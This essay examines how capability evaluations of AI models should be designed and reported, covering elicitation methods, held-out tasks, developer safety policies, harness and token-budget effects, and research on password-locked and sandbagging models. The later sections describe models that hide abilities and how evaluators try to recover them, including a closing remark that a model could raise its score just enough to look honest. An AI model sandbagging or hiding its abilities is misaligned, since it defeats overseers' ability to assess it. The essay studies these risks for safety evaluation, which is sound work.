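Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. The square root is the typical size of the error in one score, about 7 percentage points in this example. The multiplier c rises with the number of methods, from about 1.5 for ten to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. The best score among a hundred equally good methods would therefore average about 57%. Large numbers of methods are realistic, since evaluators can have a language model rewrite their prompts. Using more tasks reduces the error, and with ten methods and 200 tasks the best score averages about 45%.

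In practice the bias is usually smaller, because evaluators tend to run all the methods on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which gives no method an advantage. If this shared error accounts for half of the variance in each score, the highest of the ten averages between 47% and 48%. If every method always solves the same 20 tasks and fails the other 30, all ten score exactly 40%, and choosing the highest score introduces no bias.

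The bias is also smaller when one method is much better than the others, because that method will then score highest by being better rather than by chance. The bias is largest when an evaluator tries many small variations that make no real difference.

### Exploratory, tuning and held-out tasks

The remedy is to report a score from held-out tasks. For this, the network recommends dividing the tasks into three groups that do not overlap, and refers readers to AISI's full protocol for the details:

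| Group | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | About 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things out by hand and reading what the model does |
| Tuning | Usually 70–80% of the tasks | Comparing and improving prompts, settings and harnesses |
| Held-out | Usually 20–30% of the tasks | The final reported score |

The network describes using the same data for tuning and reporting as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

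Holding tasks back also protects against a problem that the formula leaves out. Suppose an engineer notices that the secret code in three tuning tasks is stored in a configuration file, and adds "check the configuration files first" to the prompt. The score on those tasks will rise, though the model is no better at hacking in general. The final score will exclude this gain if the codes in the held-out tasks are stored elsewhere, but will include it if those tasks are near copies of the tuning tasks.

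When tasks are scarce, the split can leave too few for a precise estimate. With 50 tasks, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration and 35 for tuning, which leaves 12. If the true rate is 40%, a single run on each of those 12 tasks has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, far too wide to tell whether the rate is below a threshold of 50%. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Its document mainly covers tests simpler than hacking, such as sets of questions and answers, for which tasks are easier to obtain.

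If a program chooses the method, the evaluator can use the tasks more efficiently by rotating the groups. The program picks the best method on 40 tasks and scores it on the other 10. It does this five times, holding out a different 10 tasks each time. The average of the five scores describes the *procedure* for choosing a method, because the program may choose a different method each time. Rotation doesn't work if a person tunes the prompts, because the person can't forget the tasks from earlier rounds.

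Held-out scores err in the opposite direction. They are fair estimates for the method the evaluator picked, but on average too low for the best method on the list, because the evaluator may pick a worse one. Suppose one method has a true rate of 50% and the other nine have 40%. With 35 tuning tasks and independent errors, the evaluator would pick the best method only about 40% of the time, so the held-out score would average about 44%, although the dated estimand is 50%.

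As with cheating, which error is worse depends on the claim. A developer who says that a model has reached a threshold should rely on the held-out score, but one who says that it is below the threshold should also report the highest tuning score. If even that score, which luck may have raised, is well below 50%, the claim is more convincing. If the tuning score is 51% and the held-out score is 44%, the developer needs more tasks before ruling out that the model is over the threshold.

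### When honest evaluators list different methods

The obvious objection to the dated estimand is that the quantity being estimated changes as methods improve. Two honest evaluators who test the same model in the same week may also list different methods. One might report 28 tasks and the other 23 because the second had not heard of a harness the first used. Under a fixed-set estimand, such a gap would mean that somebody had made a mistake, but here the evaluators may only have read different papers.

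Evaluators can deal with much of this by publishing an inventory of the methods they considered, including the ones they did not test. For the hacking example, it might look like this:

| Method | Known from | Access needed | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | Public documentation | Ordinary account | Yes |
| Published harness, one attempt | Code repository, January | Ordinary account | Yes |
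| Internal harness, ten attempts | Developer's own work, February | Ordinary account | Yes, after 200 hours of tuning |
| Fine-tuning on records of past attacks | Research paper, December | Model weights | No, because the specified attacker does not have the weights |

The second evaluator can now see which harness was missing and run it. If each evaluator has tested a method the other has not, they can combine their lists and look for the best method across both. A critic who thinks a list omits something important can name the omission.

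The last row matters because leaving out a method can hide a capability entirely. In one coding experiment in *The Elicitation Game*, researchers deliberately hid a model's abilities, and only fine-tuning brought them out. The reason for not testing fine-tuning would no longer hold if a thief could obtain the weights.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate, and to halt development if they can't. The paper concedes that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version of this rule might stop most advanced development now. An inventory is a more modest requirement. It can't prove that elicitation was adequate, but it lets other people look for gaps.

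Attackers could also use a full inventory as a manual, particularly if it included prompts that get around safeguards. Developers could publish a summary and give the details to a regulator. The Code already allows something similar, since developers can show that their results are reproducible by securely sharing their elicitation techniques with the EU's AI Office.

The result also needs an expiry date. A score for the best method known on 1 March remains correct for that date, but it becomes less useful as people invent better methods. The expiry date matters mainly for scores below the threshold, since a new method can only raise the maximum.

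The date of the testing methods also matters when developers compare models. The Code exempts a developer from some requirements if, among other conditions, a new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an older one already judged safe. Suppose the older model solved 20 tasks last year, and the new one solves 22 with this year's better harness. The new model looks more capable, but the older one might solve 24 with the same harness. The developer should test both with the same methods before drawing a conclusion.

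An expiry date helps only if the developer can still act when it arrives. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. Playing the part of a well-equipped attacker, its researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on material from the dangerous fields and taught it to use a web browser and a command line. They also had it make several attempts and selected among the answers. In aggregate, the resulting versions scored below o3, a model whose weights OpenAI had kept private. This tested the model far more thoroughly than a bare prompt would, but still with the methods of August 2025. OpenAI can't take back downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can use it with methods invented later.

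## The case for measuring what any method could reach

A developer can respond to a newly invented method only while it still controls the model. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 50 hacking tasks with the best method known on the day of release, five short of the threshold. A year later, somebody publishes a harness that raises its score to 27. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards that week, but if the developer published the weights, anyone with a copy can use the harness. The dated estimand was 20 in both cases, which is the wrong number for deciding whether to publish the weights, because people will have the model for years and will keep finding better ways to use it.

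Developers also tend to define thresholds by what a model could enable, without mentioning a method or a date. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has one threshold for systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If a model can give that help only with a harness that somebody invents next year, it arguably has the ability already.

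The argument also applies to models that a developer never meant to release, because the developer can't undo a theft of the weights either. Once other people have the weights, safeguards can't make up for an underestimate of the model's capability. Anthropic warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might be difficult or impossible for a model to pass misuse tests if its weights were released, because users could probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

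### How Anthropic's policy has treated later gains

Anthropic has changed its approach to later gains twice since 2023. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for a model that could do certain dangerous things immediately or after post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work meant applying the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, so the estimand was limited both by cost and by the techniques then known. Anthropic discussed future techniques mainly as a reason for good security, since a stolen model might become more dangerous as techniques improved.

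In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the 1% figure with a broader test. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also left headroom in case somebody stole the model, or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. The same rules appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which has also been superseded.

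This is the closest that Anthropic has come to an any-method estimand, because it covers methods that nobody had invented at the time of the test. But it leaves out unexpected breakthroughs, which matter more the longer people have the model. Suppose each six-month period carries a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would take the model over the threshold. A developer that retests every six months might reasonably accept that risk. Over three years, the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 47% if the periods are independent, and a developer that has published the weights can't respond when one happens.

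Anthropic also found later gains hard to estimate. Version 1.0 of its policy required a sixfold buffer for further scaling, so that a model in training would not overshoot a threshold between tests. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In version 2.0, it replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much training and elicitation would improve results before the next round of tests.

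Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, has no specific rule about how hard to elicit capabilities or how much to allow for later methods, and its changelog lists no change to the treatment of elicitation since version 3.0. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence about capabilities and its reasoning about risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. For the more serious thresholds, the argument should also cover modified weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

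| Version | In force from | Treatment of later gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Post-training work costing under 1% of training, with the best techniques then known | Superseded |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Headroom for advances in widely accessible techniques, except surprising ones | Superseded |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | No specific rule, but a recommended safety argument that covers theft and, at higher thresholds, modified weights | Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 |

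To be convincing, a safety argument about stolen and modified weights has to consider later methods, so Anthropic has not abandoned the idea. But two developers could follow the recommendation with different estimands, one assuming today's best fine-tuning and the other allowing for three years of progress. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

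### METR's allowance for fixable failures

METR has proposed a way to allow for later gains without doing all the elicitation in advance. Evaluators first do at least basic fine-tuning and give the model the best available harness. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily somebody could fix them.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if a little more training or a bug fix would prevent it on nearly any task, such as a refusal or a harness that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to remove real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but those that remain in the final test count as failures. METR lets evaluators choose how to treat a failure whose fix might cause problems elsewhere.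 For instance, a model might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but fail other tasks if told to check less.

Suppose a model solves 19 of the 50 hacking tasks, fails 7 for spurious reasons and genuinely fails the other 24. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 26, which is above the threshold. This may overstate the model's capability, since a model that stops refusing might still get the task wrong, but overstating is the more cautious error when the claim is that a model is *below* the threshold.

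METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin is large enough to cover later gains. Ideally, another team would then try to beat the score, and somebody would later compare the projected performance with what the model achieved. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week, and it does not ask evaluators to rule out every improvement.

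METR called these "informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories of failure behave as it expected.

### Why "any method" needs limits

Without limits on the method, the any-method estimand is close to 100% for every model. An engineer could write the solutions to all 50 hacking tasks into the prompt and have the model copy them. With enough money, the engineer could also keep training the model until it was far better, and this would count as fine-tuning. Unlimited attempts alone would be enough on some tasks. If a code is six digits long and the server allows unlimited guesses, a program that guesses at random has about a 95% chance of finding it within three million attempts. The estimand would be the same for the most advanced model in the world and for one that can barely write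 a sentence, so a developer would learn nothing about either model from it.

To make the estimand usable, an evaluator has to limit how much a method can cost, what outside help it can include and how long people can search for it.

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and the limit B is 1% of that, or $1 million, as in Anthropic's first policy. If the model solves 34 tasks after a $200,000 round of fine-tuning and 46 after a $30 million round, the estimand is at least 34, because only the first round is within the limit. A percentage of training cost is convenient, but a limit based on what attackers can afford would make more sense. For a model that cost $5 million to train, 1% is only $50,000, which many criminal groups could exceed.

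The evaluator must also specify which costs count toward B. A laboratory might spend $10 million discovering a technique that anyone can then copy for $500. If B included the cost of discovery, the estimand would leave out that technique. B should therefore cover only the cost of using a method. The evaluator should also state the prices assumed, because a run that costs $4 million today would cost $1 million in two years if the price of computing halved every year.

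A harness may include tools that can solve some of the tasks without the model. Suppose a free scanning program solves 12 of the 50 tasks alone, and the model and the scanner together solve 30. Forbidding the scanner would be unrealistic, since any attacker can download it, but the model has added only 18 tasks. The result is above a threshold of 25 tasks in total, but below a threshold of 25 more tasks than an attacker could solve without the model. The evaluator should run the same tools without the model, as a comparison group, and report both figures.

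The same rule covers a harness that passes every task to a stronger model. If the stronger model solves 41 tasks alone and the pair also solves 41, the weaker model has added nothing. Anthropic uses a similar comparison in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which concerns work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a fixed baseline, such as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline prevents a developer from excusing each new model by pointing out that the previous one was nearly as dangerous.

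Suppose the best known method solves 20 tasks today, and better methods add one task every two months. The model will reach 23 tasks after six months, 25 after ten months and 32 after two years. A developer that keeps the model on its servers and retests it every six months could use a six-month horizon and find it below the threshold. A developer that wants to publish the weights might need a horizon of two years or more. Even then, the horizon need not be infinite, because defenders may fix the weaknesses the model exploits, and attackers may switch to better models.

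A time limit changes what the evaluator is estimating. In the earlier notation, K(t + H) is the set of methods that people will know after a further period H. If all the sets have the same cost limit and rules on help, and nobody forgets a method, then

max V over K(t) ≤ max V over K(t + H) ≤ sup V over M(B)

The middle quantity is an estimand dated in the future. It depends on both the model and what researchers and criminals discover, so estimating it partly involves forecasting their discoveries. It is the most relevant of the three to an irreversible release, because a method that nobody ever finds does no harm. The any-method estimand on the right is an upper limit on it for every H, so a developer who could show that this limit was below the threshold wouldn't need to forecast anyone's discoveries.

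### Whether the bounded version meets ICH's conditions

ICH requires investigators to justify a hypothetical scenario as relevant to the decision regulators and doctors must make. It also calls for agreement that an estimand can be estimated reliably before that estimand is settled. These conditions are useful tests of the any-method estimand, though they apply only by analogy, because a future method is part of the treatment being studied and not an intercurrent event.

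The bounded version easily meets the relevance condition when a model's weights are published. People will use the model with later methods, so the scenario describes normal use more accurately than a test with today's methods does. The justification is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can restrict access if a better method appears. If the weights might be stolen, the strength of the justification is somewhere in between, and the right horizon depends on how likely a thief is to succeed.

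The condition about estimation is much harder to meet. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the effects of later enhancements "very difficult" to estimate, and it wrote in the changelog that the science of evaluations is too immature for confident predictions about the size of a buffer. An evaluator who names the any-method estimand but reports the highest score from ten tested methods has estimated only what those ten methods can reach.

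According to ICH E9(R1), investigators who can't reliably estimate the effect of greatest clinical interest might use a treatment policy estimand that they can estimate and that is still relevant. They should also report the estimand of greater interest, with its estimate and a discussion of the limitations. A developer could similarly make the dated estimand its main result, report an estimate of later performance beside it, and state the assumptions behind that estimate.

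That works well for a model on the developer's servers but less well for published weights, because the dated estimand is then only a lower limit on what matters and can't show that releasing them is safe. A regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic did to itself in version 2.2 by treating a model as over the threshold when it couldn't show the model was below it. Developers would then sometimes withhold harmless models.

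### One success and any number of failures

If one method gets a model over the threshold, that is proof the model can get there, even if every other method fails, provided the model did not cheat and the score holds up on held-out tasks.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes because, to show that no method can take the model over the threshold, an evaluator would have to rule out every method within the limits, including those nobody has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a follow-up to *Declare and Justify*, argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but, within the current paradigm, not upper bounds. It concludes that society should not rely on evaluations as the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe.

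An attacker may still succeed where many of an evaluator's attempts have failed. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from a collection of 10,000, and none of them takes the model over the threshold. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the collection would do so. That still allows for about 300 prompts that work, and an attacker needs only one. Attackers also improve promising prompts and share what works, rather than choosing prompts at random. And the 3% bound doesn't cover methods outside the collection, such as fine-tuning.

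### What an upper bound would have to assume

The best reply to this asymmetry is that scientists often put limits on things they can't observe. Physicists know that any engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, including one nobody has designed, can turn at most half of its heat into work. Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. If these inferences are acceptable, the objection that nobody can test every method doesn't seem decisive.

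The reply is right that an upper bound does not require testing every case, but each of these bounds depends on an assumption that people have good reason to believe. The limit on engines follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which no one has managed to violate in nearly two centuries of trying. The flood estimate depends on the rarest floods following the same pattern as the common ones, and it can fail badly if the climate changes.

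There is no comparable law for language models, though an evaluator can give a proof in special cases. For example, if somebody generates a long random password after training and never shows it to the model, no prompt will elicit it except by a lucky guess. Few dangerous tasks are like this, because most depend on skills and public knowledge that the model has or could acquire through fine-tuning.

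Most upper bounds will therefore look more like the flood estimate. An evaluator might find that a model solves 14 tasks on average after a week of elicitation, 19 after two weeks, 21.5 after four and 22.75 after eight. Each doubling of effort adds half as much as the one before, and if that continues, the score will never exceed 24. The evaluator would have to assume that:

- later methods will be of the same general kind as those already tried, since a first attempt at fine-tuning could start a new curve
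- the team's slowing progress reflects the model's limits and not the team's own lack of ideas
- the model is not hiding its abilities, because deliberate underperformance could also make the curve flatten

Evaluators can partly test the last assumption. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a *password-locked* model, one trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't recover the hidden ability without the password, their procedure can't support an upper bound on other models' capabilities. Recovering it would be encouraging, though a model might hide its abilities in some other way.

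Another approach is to assume that a new model will gain about as much from later methods as earlier models did. Experiments have measured past gains, and some have tried to approach a ceiling, but they did not include the new model or the later methods.

ICH says that a combination of estimand and analysis might not be acceptable for a decision if investigators can't adequately examine what happens when such assumptions fail. For elicitation, the natural way to examine this is a tipping-point analysis. A model that solves 20 tasks today will reach the threshold of 25 if later methods raise its score by a quarter, so a developer would need a very precise bound to rule that out. A model that solves 2 tasks would need to improve more than twelvefold. The developer still couldn't prove that the model won't improve that much, but a rough bound would be enough to make this reasonable to assume.

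## How much the method matters, and whether a ceiling can be measured

The choice between the three estimands would matter little if every reasonable method gave about the same score. It would also matter less if evaluators could reliably bring out everything a model can do, because the best known method would be close to the best possible one. Researchers have gathered evidence on both points, though mostly for other purposes.

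### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses. The benchmark's abstract, turn-based games come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The comparison isolates the effect of the harness unusually well because the model, the games and the date were the same, although the benchmark does not test for dangerous capabilities.

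The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses *compaction*, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

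| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

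An evaluator who listed only the Standard harness would have reported a fixed-set estimate of 62.7%, while the dated estimate was 99.9%. The better harness also cost less, so a cost limit would not have justified leaving it out. The 99.9% is the highest of six scores and may be slightly inflated by chance, but even the lowest of the six is 34 points above the best Standard score.

The scale stops at 100%, so the any-method estimand can't be much higher than 99.9%. The ceiling is easy to find here because the model has almost reached the top of the scale, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to show that a model is *below* a threshold.

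ARC Prize now reports both results, on the grounds that one harness shows how models compare under the same conditions and the other shows what a model can do with its provider's own features. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Sol would probably have gained from the other harness too, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score, though OpenAI was measuring its own model.

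The gap may be unusually large on these games because they take many turns, and a model that loses its reasoning after each turn has to work out the rules from its notes again. On a test where each question takes one request, preserving the reasoning between requests would make no difference.

### Larger token budgets on hacking tasks

AISI has measured a similar effect on tasks closer to a real hazard. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, let models work on private hacking tasks for much longer than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less.

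An average run at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive run cost less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the effect by the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. For the most capable models, the horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier listed the longest task in the suite at 12 hours.

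AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI compared seven models on this simulation and a shorter one, and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no special technical skill to get this gain.

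In AISI's tests, success rates on hacking tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 5 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling. It will solve 35% with 10 million, 40% with 20 million and 50% with 80 million. This curve shows no sign of a ceiling below 100%, whereas a curve whose gains halve with each doubling levels off. The any-method estimand therefore depends heavily on the token budget here, since the model reaches a 50% threshold with 80 million tokens but not with 20 million.

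### Tasks on which a larger budget adds little

The gains are much smaller on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same simple harness on five benchmarks outside hacking, with compaction and up to 999 submissions per attempt. They compared the scores at the largest budget that evaluators usually allow with the scores at a larger one:

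| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
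| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results vary widely around the two larger averages, and McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because evaluators already allow so many tokens. When AISI measures from 1 million tokens instead, it puts the improvement on software tasks at about 25% by 10 million. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within a budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets weak feedback or none.

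Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback that a real user could not give. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. Repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is a high estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. For a hacking task, the same feedback is often realistic, since an attacker usually knows whether an intrusion has worked.

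Newer models gain more from larger token budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a developer tests with a small budget and adds a safety margin based on earlier models, the margin will tend to be too small for the next model. Harnesses may matter less for newer models, since Epoch AI found that they matter most for weaker ones. A developer would therefore need separate margins for the harness and the budget, and would need to re-estimate both for each generation.

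### Gains from techniques invented after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to compare many techniques. It reviews published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, harnesses, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. The techniques helped on different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

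How much an elicitation technique matters for a threshold depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a hacking score, a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase adds about 7 points, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase adds about 13. If the tenfold increase adds 30 points instead, the same techniques add about 21 and 39.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish a technique that works than one that fails, so a typical technique probably improves performance less than the survey suggests. Combining techniques could improve performance more than any one of them alone, though not necessarily by the sum of their gains. If a better prompt and a better harness both work by making the model check its answers, using both may help little more than using one.

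### Rerunning an old model with new methods

Changing the method has raised the same model's score by anything from a fraction of a point to 37 points, so no single safety margin can work for all tests. This range also supports using the dated estimand rather than one standard harness for threshold decisions, because on some tests the standard harness missed more than a third of what the model could do. But these comparisons are between methods that already existed. They show how far the fixed-set estimand can fall below the dated one, and give only a lower limit on the distance from either to the any-method estimand.

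Researchers could measure the growth over time directly by testing an open-weight model from 2024 on the same unpublished tasks with the best methods of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The weights haven't changed, so any improvement would come from the methods. The researchers would have to apply the same cost limit throughout and exclude help from stronger models, such as fine-tuning on a newer model's answers. This would estimate how far the dated estimand rises in two years, which a developer needs to know before publishing weights. Repeating the test with models from several generations would show whether the rise is getting larger or smaller.

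### Searching for a capability that somebody has hidden

Chemists check a laboratory's measurements by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing how much the laboratory finds. Password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, allow a similar check on elicitation.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless they were given a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one set of problems also unlocked performance on others, and sometimes abilities locked behind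 a different password.

Recovery depended on the quality of the examples. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but short of its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts, often recovered most of the performance. On one task, explaining the mistakes in a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference answers never brought the model up to the level that the password unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues think the model probably couldn't imitate those answers well.

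These models were small, and the good examples for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4, which was far more capable. A team testing the most capable model has no stronger model to supply examples. If the hidden ability also exceeds that of human experts, the team may have no good examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may then be unreliable.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), only fine-tuning could undo the lock based on *circuit breaking*, a technique meant to scramble a model's internal processing of chosen material.

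### A contest between hiders and finders

The researchers in those experiments knew that their models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging, the concealment of one's true abilities, without that knowledge. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had trained them.

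The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting was particularly misleading, because Cedar, a sandbagging model, improved less than two honest models did. Some prompts that raised honest models' scores were unrelated to the task.

The team then had up to 80 more person-hours in which it could also train the models. The results of the three kinds of training, including some runs that the researchers did after the contest, were:

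| Training | Cedar (sandbagged on many tests) | Oak (sandbagged on one hacking test) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct example from the same test | Rose above the level the password unlocked | Rose by about 35 points | Rose by up to 10 points on some tests, and more on tic-tac-toe |
| An example from a different test | Often rose strongly | Hardly changed on the hacking test | Sometimes rose by about 10 points |
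| Training not to refuse requests | Did not improve | Did not improve | Did not improve |

The second team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test. It failed at detection because rises in honest models' scores caused false alarms. But a 10-point rise in an honest model's score is useful to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, because that evaluator doesn't need to know why the score was low.

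The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. Either the password didn't unlock everything or the example taught the model something new. The known hidden ability was therefore a lower limit on what elicitation could reach, not a ceiling. Part of the gain from training may be luck, because Taylor and colleagues describe choosing the training stage that scored highest on the test itself.

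On tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen in the example. A score of nearly 100% is therefore weak evidence of skill at the game, and an evaluator who counted it would credit the model with the trainer's knowledge.

It is surprising that refusal training failed, because it had worked in earlier experiments, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier training material was often much closer to the tests. They also caution that both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and that ten models over two games, with one team of finders, are too few to estimate a success rate.

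### Recovering ability by switching off parts of a model

A more recent approach changes the model's internal activity. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied *attention heads*, the components of a language model that draw on earlier parts of the text. They told four open models to answer 400 general-knowledge questions correctly, then gave them instructions and incentives to answer wrongly. In every model, the activity of related heads became less closely linked when the model underperformed.

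Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off a small share of the heads, those whose links had weakened most. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads, this recovered more of the lost accuracy, on average, than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

The researchers chose the heads by comparing each model's activity when it was trying with its activity when it was not. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging without being told to may never have seen it try. Telling the model to be honest might not help, because if the model ignored the instruction, the evaluator would have two recordings of the same behaviour. Niyigaba and colleagues also report that their measurements improve other elicitation methods, including fine-tuning.

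### Why planted capabilities may be easier or harder to recover

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals they have acquired or through reasoning during the test. A password lock is typically added to a finished model through brief training, which may leave the original ability almost intact, so a little more training can remove the lock. Researchers who lock a model also know which ability to look for and have a test that measures it, while an evaluator looking for natural capabilities may lack both that knowledge and a suitable test.

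A model that reasons about its situation could also resist in ways a password lock does not. It might learn from the training examples that evaluators want a higher score and raise its performance just enough to look honest.

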